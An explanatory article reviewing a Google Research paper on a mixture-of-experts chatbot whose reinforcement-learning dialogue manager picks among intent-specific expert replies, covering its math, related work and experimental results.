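# Yinlam Chow's mixture-of-experts approach to dialogue management with reinforcement learning

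## What problem in conversation was the paper trying to solve?

*A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (2023) is a machine-learning paper by Yinlam Chow, Aza Tulepbergenov, Ofir Nachum, Dhawal Gupta, Moonkyung Ryu, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Craig Boutilier of Google Research. It proposes a chatbot in which several specialised language models, called experts, each write a candidate reply with a different intent, such as asking a question or sounding cheerful. A dialogue manager then picks which reply the bot says. The authors train the manager by reinforcement learning ("RL" in the title), aiming for choices that benefit the whole conversation. The complete system, which they call a mixture-of-experts language model (MoE-LM), consists of a general "primitive" model, the experts made from it, and the manager.

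The May 2022 preprint, Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022), has six authors, and Gupta is not among them. The work appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2022 and, in its final version, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Kigali in 2023. The preprint and the ICLR paper have the same argument in their introductions but different training algorithms and results.

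### A conversation as a decision problem

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the conversation so far, X, it estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole reply Y is the product of the steps:

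p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) · …

An utterance is one complete reply by the user or the bot. Standard training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the utterances people gave in recorded conversations. This kind of imitation is called "behavioural cloning".

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical score for each, and learns which choices lead to a high total. Researchers usually describe this mathematically as a Markov decision process. In a conversation, the program might have to choose a reply to a user who opens with "I failed my driving test today."

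- The state is everything the two sides have said so far, at this point one sentence.
- The action is the bot's next utterance.
- The transition is the user's response, which the bot cannot know in advance and can only treat as a matter of probability.
- The reward is a number that measures the user's satisfaction after the exchange.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

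A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after, and so on.

An example with invented scores shows how the discount factor, γ, affects what the bot should say. If the bot says "That's a shame", the user replies "Yeah", which scores 0, and later messages also score 0. If the bot asks "What went wrong?", the user relives hitting the kerb in front of the examiner, which scores −0.6. But that answer gives the bot something specific to respond to, and its next utterance brings a grateful message that scores +0.9. With γ at 0.8, the value Chow and colleagues used, asking is worth −0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.12, so the bot should ask. With γ at 0, only the −0.6 counts, so the bot should say "That's a shame". The two replies have equal value when γ is two thirds.

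### Why imitation makes a dull partner

Chatbots that learn by imitation tend to give safe, commonplace answers such as "I don't know" whatever the user has written (Li, Galley and colleagues, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, 2015). *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes this to the data, because generic replies recur constantly in recorded conversation while any one specific reply is rare. For example, if 100 people answered the driving-test message, ten might write "I'm sorry" while the other 90 each wrote something different about examiners, parking or a third attempt. A model that imitates them well would give "I'm sorry" a probability of about 10 per cent and each of the other replies about 1 per cent, so the generic reply would be the most likely one even though 90 of the 100 people wrote something more specific.

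One remedy is to score a reply in both directions, by how likely the reply is given the question and how likely the question is given the reply. "I don't know" is a likely answer to most questions, but it loses points because nobody could guess the question from it. This scoring improves individual replies but not the conversation as a whole. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two bots with this remedy talk to each other, and in one sample chat the bots reached "See you later" and kept repeating it. Each "See you later" is a good answer to the one before, so the fault is visible only over several turns, and the bots had been trained on one turn at a time.

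Human raters can also overlook how generic a reply is. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, collected almost 200,000 ratings of single replies and noticed that raters often scored generic ones too high. A generic reply may be acceptable once but spoil a conversation when repeated. To correct the scores, the team manually lowered the top ratings of replies from the components that most often gave generic ones.

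Early evidence supported this case for reinforcement learning in dialogue. Li, Monroe and colleagues trained a bot on rewards from simulated conversations and asked judges to compare it with the two-way scoring model. The new bot won 40 per cent of comparisons on single replies and lost 36 per cent, but on five-turn conversations it won 72 per cent and lost 12 per cent.

### Ten choices in place of 10⁸⁰

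A reinforcement learner has to find out which actions are good, and in conversation there are a great many actions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and replies of 20 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible replies. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the learner must still search among them. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with the length of the reply and as a power of the vocabulary size. In this example, doubling the length squares the count, while doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by about a million. Chow and colleagues write that the space grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary, which is not strictly correct.

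In word-level reinforcement learning, each word is an action, so the bot chooses among 10,000 options 20 times per reply instead of comparing all 10⁸⁰ possible replies at once. This makes each choice manageable but creates a long sequence of choices. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) point out in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that a conversation easily spans hundreds of words, and that the learner must work out which of them earned the reward. If the user cheers up after "Lots of people pass the second time", it is hard to tell how much each word contributed. Learning is therefore slow and often settles on a poor policy.

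In the MoE-LM, the dialogue manager chooses whole utterances rather than building replies word by word. If ten experts each offer one reply per turn, a five-turn chat has 10⁵ possible sequences of choices, compared with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20-word replies.

The manager can only choose among the sentences the experts propose. In the example, if none of the ten candidates asks what went wrong with the driving test, the manager cannot take the better course. The experts still have to find sensible sentences among 10⁸⁰ strings, using what the primitive model learned from recorded text. The approach therefore helps only if the candidates are good and differ from one another. Chow's later work is relevant to whether the argument still holds for today's far more fluent models.

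### Earlier systems and their faults

Dialogue researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, at first with moves that designers wrote by hand. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a spoken system that told people about things to do in New Jersey. Training on conversations with human users measurably improved it. Systems of this type choose among "dialogue acts", such as asking for a detail or confirming one. They suit tasks in which designers can list every useful move in advance. Chow and colleagues argue that designers can't do this for open conversation. For example, a list of moves written for a museum search wouldn't include a useful reply to someone who has failed a driving test.

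The closest predecessor of the MoE-LM is MILABOT, a chatbot that Serban and colleagues built for an Amazon competition. It had 22 response models, some based on templates and others on neural networks. A dialogue manager collected their candidate replies. If none had fixed priority, it chose one using a policy trained partly with reinforcement learning. Users in the semi-finals gave MILABOT an average rating of 3.15 out of 5.

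Chow and colleagues mention MILABOT twice, once among systems that depend on hand-crafted representations and once among hierarchical language models. They say their design differs from the hierarchical ones because it learns both the experts and the manager, and because the manager receives the proposed replies as well as the state of the conversation. Neither point clearly separates it from MILABOT, because MILABOT's policy also scored the candidate replies and many of its response models had learned from data. A clearer difference is that MILABOT's candidates came from separate programs with assorted topics and strategies, whereas the MoE-LM's experts are versions of one model, each trained for its own intent.

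Li, Monroe and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to change the language model itself. They define an action as a whole utterance and call the action space infinite, but training adjusts the probabilities of individual words, so both Zhao and colleagues and Chow and colleagues count the system as word-level. The known danger of this approach is that the bot drifts away from human language, because strings that no person would write can still earn reward.

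KL-control is a defence against that drift. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained bots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. They subtracted from the reward a penalty for departing from the original language model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the policy q maximises

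E[reward] / c − KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the original model and the constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If the original model gave a word a probability of 0.01 and the new policy gives it 0.5, choosing that word costs ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The word has to earn at least that much in scaled reward to be worth the departure.

Without the KL-control penalty, one of Jaques and colleagues' bots learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill each reply to the 30-token limit, with lines like "where did you say to me?" Human raters gave it a total of 11.91 on five seven-point scales, against 14.67 for the best bot with the penalty. The penalty kept the bot fluent, but a footnote in the paper reports that the trained bots did not beat the original model on rated quality, only on the positive reactions they drew from users. Chow and colleagues criticize the penalty for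 leaving the action space unchanged, with 20,000 words to choose from at each step.

Hierarchical models split the work between two levels. Zhao and colleagues had the bot choose a compact code for each reply and left the wording to a decoder, a network that turns the code into text, so the bot made one decision per turn instead of one per word. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, built a similar system called VHRL, in which a "manager" picks a vector of numbers that stands for the coming utterance and a "worker" writes the words. A hundred paid raters chatted with the bots and scored them on four seven-point scales. VHRL totalled 14.49, slightly more than the 14.27 for the same model before any reinforcement learning, while a version trained at the word level scored slightly less, at 13.84.

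VHRL counts against the claim that only the MoE-LM learns both levels, because Saleh and colleagues trained its manager and worker together. A variant that trained them separately fell to 12.24. The MoE-LM differs from VHRL in that its manager chooses among finished sentences, while VHRL's manager picks a vector before any words are generated.

Chow and colleagues also object to hand-picked reward weights, which they say often fail to reflect what success in the conversation is. Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, but designers want many things from a chatbot, so earlier work combined several scores into one. Li, Monroe and colleagues gave weights of 0.25 to being easy to answer, 0.25 to bringing in new information and 0.5 to coherence. VHRL's main comparison used a weighted sum of five scores: positive sentiment, questions, low repetition, similarity to the user's message and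 low toxicity. Li, Monroe and colleagues had already conceded that no reward written by hand could cover everything that makes a conversation good.

Saleh and colleagues added several competing goals together because a bot can exploit a single goal more easily. When they rewarded a word-level bot for questions alone, it repeated the same question, and raters gave it 9.80, the lowest total of the ten single-reward bots. The MoE-LM addresses this problem by assigning each goal for the bot's own style to a separate expert, so the manager's reward can measure only the user's satisfaction. In the experiments, Chow and colleagues still added two weighted terms, with 0.75 on the sentiment of the user's latest message and 0.25 on its improvement over the earlier ones. That sum is smaller and more coherent than VHRL's five terms, but choosing which experts to build also required a judgement about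 what a good chatbot does.

### The other "mixture of experts"

Many current large language models are also called "mixture of experts" models, but their experts are blocks inside the network, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives the standard form. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix of learned weights to get one score per expert. The highest-scoring experts run, and the layer blends their outputs in proportion to the scores. Models use this design because, as *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) explains, leaving most experts idle for any given token lets capacity grow without a matching rise in computation.

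In Chow's approach, every expert has a named intent and writes a complete, readable utterance. The dialogue manager keeps one utterance and discards the rest, so adding experts adds computation. The manager learns from the user's reaction, whereas a router inside a mixture-of-experts language model normally learns from next-token prediction. The manager also makes only one decision per reply, while a model with 30 routed layers makes 600 routing decisions for a 20-token reply.

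## How does the system learn to write different kinds of reply?

Chow and colleagues first train the primitive model on recorded conversations so that it can give many different replies to the same message. They then make each expert by training a small network that steers the primitive model towards one intent.

### The primitive model

The primitive model has three parts.

- The encoder, Φ, turns the conversation so far, X, into a vector of numbers, z.
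- A small network, G₀, takes z and gives the centre and width of a Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. The model draws a random point, z′, from this curve.
- The decoder, Ψ, turns z′ into an utterance, word by word.

The vectors z and z′ are points in the latent space. After "I failed my driving test today", one point might produce "That's a shame" and another "What went wrong?" The primitive model first makes a random choice that affects the whole reply, whereas an ordinary language model makes random choices only as it picks each word.

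Different points therefore have to lead to different replies. During training, an extra network, ρ, receives both the conversation and the reply a person actually gave, Y, and produces a Gaussian for that pair. The decoder then has to reconstruct the reply from a point drawn from ρ. Training minimises

E[−log Ψ(Y | z′)], with z′ drawn from ρ(z′ | z, Y),

subject to the limit

E[KL(ρ(z′ | z, Y) ‖ G₀(z′ | z))] ≤ ε_KL.

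The first expression is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the recorded reply a high probability. The second keeps ρ close to G₀, because in a real conversation nobody knows the reply in advance and G₀ alone has to supply the points.

Chow and colleagues keep the limit on KL divergence loose. Suppose the latent space has one dimension and all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, with G₀ centred on 0. Placing "That's a shame" at −2 and "What went wrong?" at +2 gives each reply a KL divergence of 2²/2 = 2. If the limit were 0, ρ would have to place both replies at 0, and the point passed to the decoder would not distinguish them.

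This design resembles a variational autoencoder, which in its standard form adds the reconstruction loss and the KL divergence with equal weight. If the decoder can model the data without z′, using z′ only increases the total loss, so the model may learn to ignore it. Chow and colleagues avoid this by giving the KL term a weight far below 1. However, the decoder trains on points from ρ but later receives points from G₀, and the lower the KL weight, the less alike those points may be.

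In *OPAL* (2020), Ajay, Kumar and colleagues developed this objective for simulated robots. In one task, an ant-shaped robot had to cross a maze, and each latent vector stood for ten steps of movement. Learning to choose among these vectors raised the success rate in the large maze from 14.9 to 70.3 per cent. When the team made each vector stand for a single step, the results fell to about the level of the standard method. The gain therefore came largely from treating a run of steps as one action, just as the MoE-LM treats a run of words as one action.

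The implementation splits each latent vector into blocks of 16 numbers and sets one number in each block to 1 and the rest to 0, whereas the equations use a smooth Gaussian. A vector of 128 numbers thus becomes eight choices among 16 options, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. A setting called the target entropy controls how random the encoder's choices are. To stop ρ and G₀ from satisfying the KL limit trivially, Chow and colleagues add a term to it that compares the recorded reply with other candidates.

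### Can one decoder serve every expert?

Chow and colleagues give a mathematical argument that all the experts can share one encoder and decoder. It uses total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when two models give every reply the same probability and 1 when they have no replies in common. They call a model "ξ-common" if its average distance from the recorded conversations is at most ξ. Lemma 1 states that if the reconstruction loss is ε, there is a latent distribution G that, with the shared encoder and decoder, gives a model LM satisfying

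E[TV(LM_ξ, LM)] ≤ ξ + √(½(ε + H)).

Here LM_ξ is any ξ-common model, and H is the average log-probability of the recorded replies under their true distribution. In words, the shared decoder can approximate any behaviour that is common in the data, and does so more closely as reconstruction improves.

The bound is wrong as printed. H is zero or negative, and far below zero when many replies are possible. Suppose half of people answer the driving-test message with "That's a shame" and half with "What went wrong?" Suppose also that each reply has its own point, from which the decoder writes the right reply half the time and gibberish otherwise. Then H = −ln 2 and ε = ln 2, so the term under the root is 0, and for ξ = 0 the lemma implies a perfect match. But the model writes gibberish half the time, so the true distance is 0.5. If the decoder is right more than half the time, the term under the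 root is negative and the bound is meaningless.

The mistake comes from OPAL, a paper by Ajay and colleagues. Chow and colleagues say in the preprint's checklist that they cite their theory instead of proving it, and their Lemma 1 rests on a theorem from OPAL. The proof of that theorem starts with points drawn at random from the averaged distribution, then replaces them with points the encoder produced for the sequence being reconstructed. The decoder does much better with the encoder's points, so the replacement understates the error.

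A standard inequality for variational autoencoders gives a valid version for the primitive model itself:

ξ + √(½(ε + H + K)),

where K is the average KL divergence between ρ and G₀, the quantity that training limits to ε_KL. In the example K is also ln 2 if G₀ picks the two points equally often, so the bound is 0.59, safely above the true distance of 0.5. However, no distance can exceed 1, so the bound is useless once the sum in brackets reaches 2. A loose limit allows K to be large, so the choice that encourages variety also weakens the guarantee.

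Corollary 1 extends the argument to the experts. If ℓ_i is the score for intent i and L_i is a model's average score, then

|L_i(LM_i) − L_i(LM_i,ξ)| ≤ 2‖ℓ_i‖∞ · (ξ + √(½(ε + H))),

where LM_i is the trained expert, LM_i,ξ is the best possible model for that intent, and ‖ℓ_i‖∞ is the largest possible size of the score. The corollary inherits the faulty root, and it also needs the best possible model to be ξ-common with a small ξ. That is unlikely for a specialist. The best model for asking questions always asks one. If a fifth of the recorded replies are questions, its distance from the data is at least 0.8, and the bound on the shortfall is at least 1.6. Question scores run from 0 to 1, so a shortfall of 1.6 is impossible anyway. The two results explain why the design might work, but the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

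### Training an expert

To make an expert, Chow and colleagues leave the encoder and decoder unchanged and train a new latent network, G_i. This network takes the encoded conversation and outputs the centre and width of a new Gaussian. In MoE-4, the largest version trained from scratch, it has one hidden layer of 256 units.

Training uses REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method. The expert draws a point, the decoder turns it into an utterance, and a classifier or rule gives the utterance an intent score. The update is

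(μ_i, σ_i) ← (μ_i, σ_i) + α · E[ℓ_i(X, Y) · ∇ log G_i(z′ | z)],

where μ_i and σ_i set the centre and width of the Gaussian and α is the learning rate. To make learning steadier, Chow and colleagues subtract from each score the average that the decoder achieves without the expert.

For example, suppose a question expert in one dimension has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws the point 0.5, which produces "What went wrong?" and scores 1. If the average score is 0.2, the advantage is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the centre moves 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 towards that point. A statement would score 0, and the centre would move away from the point that produced it.

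The discount factor here is 0, so an expert learns only to show its intent in the current utterance, while the manager accounts for later turns.

The experiments use nine intents.

- **Positive sentiment, negative sentiment, joy, optimism, anger and sadness** get their scores from a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa.
- **Question** scores 1 if the utterance has both a question word and a question mark, and 0 otherwise.
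- **Sentiment coherence**, meant as a measure of empathy, compares the classifier's output for the bot's utterance with its output for the user's.
- **Exploration** is higher when the utterance differs more in meaning from the conversation so far.

An expert can raise some of these scores without writing a good reply. One Cornell question expert produced "what ? what ? because he was worried about ?", which satisfies the rule but makes little sense. In a sample Reddit conversation, all four candidates from the joy expert begin with "haha", including one in which the speaker describes having a hard time. An irrelevant remark can also score well on exploration. The expert's objective has no penalty for moving away from the primitive model, so fluency depends on the unchanged decoder.

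Chow and colleagues call their experts "plug-and-play language models", after the PPLM method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019. They describe PPLM as weighted imitation, which gives recorded replies more weight if they show the desired intent. It has little to learn from when an intent is rare in the data. Chow's experts learn from scores on newly generated utterances, so they need no recorded examples at this stage, though the decoder must have learned such language earlier.

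The original PPLM worked differently from this description. It left a pre-trained language model's weights unchanged and used a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal activations during text generation, so it is unclear which method the paper's "PPLM" results represent.

### How much variety did the primitive model gain?

Chow and colleagues trained the system on two collections of conversations. Cornell Movie contains conversations from films, with a median length of three utterances. Reddit Casual is about three times as large and contains informal online conversations, with a median length of seven utterances.

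Chow and colleagues built four small versions of the MoE-LM. MoE-1 and MoE-2 use simple two-layer transformers. MoE-3 uses a pre-trained 12-layer BERT, a language encoder from Google, and MoE-4 uses a two-layer BERT encoder trained from scratch. They used eight machines, each with one Nvidia P100 graphics card.

For each of 100 test conversations, every model wrote 25 replies. A sentence encoder turned the replies into vectors, and the diversity score measured how evenly these spread over different directions:

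diversity = (‖s‖₁/‖s‖₂ − 1) / (√d − 1),

where s is the list of d singular values, which give the spread in each direction. The score is 0 if all the replies point the same way and 1 if they spread equally in every direction. The team also measured perplexity, using the language model GPT-2 to judge how predictable the replies were. A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

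The Reddit results below include ratings by people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Target entropy | Diversity | Perplexity | Rated fluency | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-1 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 27.4 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| MoE-2 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 38.8 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| MoE-3 | 0.1 | 0.089 | 41.4 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| MoE-4 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 50.2 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Plain transformer | – | 0.087 | 19.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

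MoE-4's replies were nearly twice as diverse as the plain transformer's. When a user wrote that things had been good lately, all five sample replies from MoE-1 were variations on "but my outlook on life is still meh". MoE-4's replies included "i 'm so happy for you" and "can you describe what happened ?"

Chow and colleagues write that their models gained this diversity "without sacrificing much on accuracy", because perplexity stayed "quite low". On Reddit, MoE-4's perplexity was 2.6 times the transformer's, which is hard to call a small loss. But perplexity is a poor measure of accuracy here. A bot that always said "I don't know" would be very predictable, so a more varied bot should have somewhat higher perplexity. Greater variety does not explain the result for MoE-3, which had twice the transformer's perplexity but was no more diverse. The claim is better supported on Cornell, where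 MoE-4 had higher diversity than the transformer (0.17 against 0.060) and lower perplexity (48.1 against 71.3).

It is also unclear how uncertain these results are, because the ICLR paper calls its error figures standard errors, while the preprint called them standard deviations. For perplexity on Reddit, these figures are 28.1 for MoE-4 and 15.5 for the transformer. If they are standard errors, the gap between the models could be due to chance, but if they are standard deviations over 100 conversations, the gap is almost ten times its standard error.

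Chow and colleagues attribute the diversity of MoE-2 and MoE-4 to training the encoder and decoder together and to using large enough latent networks. But those two versions also had a target entropy of 1.0, while the others had 0.1. MoE-3 and MoE-4 have latent networks of the same size but differ in both their encoders and their target entropy, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

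Fifty people rated 100 message-reply pairs from each model. A reply passed if it scored at least 0.5, and the figures in the table appear to be the share that passed. The paper reports 500 ratings for five models, or one per pair, so there is no way to tell whether raters agreed. MoE-4 scored 0.69 for diversity against the transformer's 0.47, a gap too large to put down to chance. Its lower fluency score, 0.65 against 0.70, could be due to chance. MoE-2 scored higher than the transformer on both measures, so it better supports the claim that replies can be more varied without being less fluent.

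### Do the experts show their intents?

Chow and colleagues then scored each expert on its own intent. They compared the experts with PPLM and with separate transformers, each trained end to end on a single intent score. These are the Reddit results.

| Intent | MoE-4 | PPLM | Separate transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Exploration | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.41 | 0.44 | 3.53 |
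| Negative sentiment | 1.80 | 0.69 | 1.89 |
| Sentiment coherence | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Joy | 2.05 | 0.31 | 2.88 |
| Optimism | 1.57 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Anger | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| Sadness | 1.97 | 0.98 | 2.35 |

The paper does not explain the scale of its scores, so they are useful only for comparing models on the same intent. For instance, the question rule can give only 0 or 1, yet the separate transformer's average question score on Cornell is 2.20.

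MoE-4 clearly beat PPLM on questions and on the six emotional tones, but not on exploration or sentiment coherence, the only two intents whose scores depend on the conversation as well as on the bot's own words. The experts became better at adopting a tone than at responding to the user. The separate transformer scored 0.72 for coherence, which suggests that a higher score was possible.

The separate transformers scored highest on all nine intents, though often by a small margin. The MoE-LM is smaller, because its nine experts share one encoder and one decoder, while each separate transformer needs its own. Each expert adds only a small latent network, with roughly 400,000 weights if MoE-4's latent vectors have 768 numbers. A designer can also add or remove an expert without retraining the rest.

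Which version worked best depended on the amount of data. On the smaller Cornell collection, MoE-2's positive-sentiment expert scored 3.55, while MoE-4's scored only 1.02. Chow and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted, learning details of the training examples that did not apply to new conversations.

Thirty more people rated five of the Reddit experts, judging 50 pairs for each combination of model and intent.

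| Model | Fluency | Question | Positive | Negative | Joy | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-3 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| MoE-4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The transformer in this comparison was probably the plain one, since a version trained to ask questions would be unlikely to score as low as 0.12 on them. If so, the comparison shows only that training for an intent helps. The raters did not judge PPLM. With 50 pairs per figure, differences of less than about 0.2 could be chance, so MoE-4 clearly leads both other models only on questions.

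For positive sentiment, the classifier scored MoE-4 well above MoE-3 (3.41 to 1.23), but the raters scored MoE-3 higher (0.64 to 0.46). The difference between the raters' scores is small enough that it might be chance, but their scores don't support the classifier's large lead for MoE-4. The dialogue manager learns from a reward that the same classifier supplies.

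## How does it choose a reply, and does it plan ahead?

At each turn, the dialogue manager receives the encoded conversation, z, and all the candidate utterances. A learned Q-function estimates how much total future reward would follow from saying each candidate now, and the bot says the one with the highest estimate:

reply = argmax Q(z, a), where a ranges over the candidates.

In the sample chats from Chow and colleagues, the primitive model and the nine experts each generate two candidate replies, and the manager chooses among the 20. Because the manager scores finished sentences, it can pass over an expert that has generated nonsense on that turn.

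Suppose a user writes "I start a new job on Monday." Reply A, "Congratulations!", brings a happy "Thank you!", after which the chat runs dry. Its rewards over three turns are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Reply B, "What will you be doing?", brings a plain factual answer, but then the user warms to the subject, and the rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.8, the correct Q-values are

Q(A) = 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.744

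Q(B) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.964

and the bot should ask the question. With γ at 0, "Congratulations!" wins. The most direct test of whether a manager plans ahead is therefore to compare it with one that has γ set to 0.

### The reward

The reward depends on the sentiment of the user's next message:

r = 0.75 · s₊ + 0.25 · (s₊ − s̄),

where s₊ is the score of that message and s̄ is a weighted average over the conversation so far. The oldest utterance counts most in the average, and each later one counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it. If the conversation consists only of "I failed my driving test today", which scores −0.6, and the next message scores 0.5, the reward is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.65.

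The second term has little influence on the manager's choice. All candidates at a given turn share the same s̄, so the term can't change which one earns the highest immediate reward. It affects only later turns, because a happy message now raises the average that later messages are compared against.

The test conversations last at most five turns, so Chow and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The fifth reward then counts about 0.41 times as much as the first.

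### Learning from recorded conversations

Chow and colleagues trained managers in two ways. In offline reinforcement learning, the manager learns only from recorded conversations. The standard method, Q-learning, adjusts the Q-function until

Q(z, a) = r + γ · max Q(z₊, a₊),

where z₊ is the conversation after the user's answer and a₊ is the bot's next utterance. The maximum covers replies that nobody gave in the recordings, and the Q-function can only guess their value. Some guesses are too high, the maximum tends to pick those, and the error then spreads to the values of earlier replies.

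Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov and two colleagues published in 2021, avoids taking this maximum. It trains a second function, V(z), to estimate the value of a nearly best reply among those in the data. Training minimises

E[(r + γV(z₊) − Q(z, a))²] + λ · E[L_τ(Q(z, a) − V(z))],

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. L_τ is a lopsided squared error, which multiplies the error by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when V is too high. For example, suppose people gave two replies equally often at the same point, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. With τ at 0.5, V settles at the average, 0.5. With τ at 0.9, it settles at 0.9, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the better reply.

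IQL therefore never has to estimate the value of replies outside the dataset during training. But the same difficulty arises when the bot is in use, because the manager then has to score replies the experts have just generated.

### Practising on a simulated user

The other way is model-based reinforcement learning. Chow and colleagues first train a model of the user to predict the user's answer to any bot utterance. This model shares the primitive model's encoder but has its own decoder. They then generate conversations between the user model and the bot, and train the manager on those. The experts write candidates at every simulated turn, so Q-learning takes its maximum over a short list of actual candidates. The manager also learns from simulated reactions to the experts' own sentences, which are not in the recordings.

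For the test, the bots talked to another simulated user, DialoGPT, a language model that Microsoft trained on Reddit discussions. Chow and colleagues compared their approach with VHRL, Saleh and colleagues' hierarchical model. They used MoE-4 for Reddit and MoE-2 for Cornell. The figures below are the total sentiment of the user's messages.

| Design and algorithm | Reddit, model-based | Reddit, offline | Cornell, model-based | Cornell, offline |
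|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-LM, IQL | 4.55 | 0.90 | 1.46 | −1.30 |
| MoE-LM, ensemble of Q-functions | 4.14 | 0.18 | 0.34 | −1.56 |
| MoE-LM, KL-control | 3.94 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −1.26 |
| VHRL, REINFORCE | 3.85 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −1.32 |
| VHRL, KL-control | 3.95 | 0.20 | 0.52 | −1.55 |
| VHRL, soft actor-critic | 3.93 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −1.48 |

Practice with the simulated user made the largest difference and raised every system's score on both datasets. The MoE-LM with IQL had the highest total in three of the four columns. On Reddit, it scored 4.55, compared with 3.85 for VHRL with REINFORCE.

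However, these results do not separate the effect of the design from that of the algorithm, because KL-control is the only algorithm that Chow and colleagues ran on both designs. With KL-control, the two designs score about the same on Reddit after model-based training (3.94 and 3.95), VHRL scores higher on Cornell, and the MoE-LM scores higher in both offline columns. IQL might have helped VHRL just as much, but they did not try that combination. The two designs also had different training rewards, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. VHRL's included terms for the bot's own style, while the table measures only the user's sentiment.

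A reply can have a high Q-value and still make no sense. In one sample Cornell conversation, the user's message ends with "excuse me". The 20 candidates included "what 's the matter ?", with a Q-value of −0.08. The manager, trained with KL-control, instead chose "it 's so beautiful . he was crazy about you .", with a Q-value of 0.37. The simulated user answered "i 'm glad to know", so the choice may well have earned a good reward.

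The ICLR paper doesn't compare its manager with one whose γ is 0, so its results can't show whether the manager looked beyond the next message.

### Three algorithms built for the experts

Gupta, Chow and colleagues made that comparison in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (2023). They also designed three algorithms that use the experts during training, whereas ordinary offline IQL learns only from what people said.

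In **Stochastic-action IQL (SAIQL)**, the experts generate candidates for each recorded conversation, and V learns the value of a nearly best candidate rather than of a nearly best human reply. This fits the manager's task better, since the manager can only choose from what the experts offer. The drawback is that the experts have to generate all those candidates for the training data.

**Follow-the-Leading-Expert (FtLE)** learns a separate Q-function for each expert, which estimates what would happen if that expert wrote every reply from now on. The manager scores each candidate with the Q-function of the expert that wrote it. In the new-job example, FtLE would value "What will you be doing?" as though the bot were going to keep asking questions. The estimate ignores the manager's ability to switch experts at the next turn. Gupta and colleagues call the method a heuristic, because finding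 the best mixture of experts exactly is computationally intractable.

**MoE-VRL** does allow for switching. It treats the choice of expert, i, as the action and learns a value Λ(z, i) that satisfies

Λ(z, i) = r + γ · max Λ(z₊, i₊).

With ten experts, the maximum is easy to calculate. The manager finds the expert with the highest value and uses that expert's Q-function to score all the candidates, so a sentence from a different expert can be chosen.

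The recordings do not show which expert a human reply belongs to, so for FtLE and MoE-VRL, Gupta and colleagues assigned each reply to the expert most likely to have written it. Some human replies are presumably unlike anything the experts would write, but the method has to assign those too.

The experiments used MoE-2 on both datasets. Ten experts, including the primitive model, each wrote five candidates per turn, so the manager had 50 to choose from. Chats again lasted five turns with DialoGPT as the user and γ at 0.8, but the reward was now only the sentiment of the next message. The manager now picked a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(βQ), rather than always taking the top one. A larger β shifts more of the probability to candidates with high Q-values.

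"Model-based" also has a different meaning here. All the managers trained offline, and the user model came in only when they chose a reply. For each candidate, a "model-free" manager used the learned Q-function directly, while a model-based one predicted the user's answer and calculated

Q ≈ predicted reward + γ · V(conversation after the predicted answer).

The scores are averages over 100 conversations.

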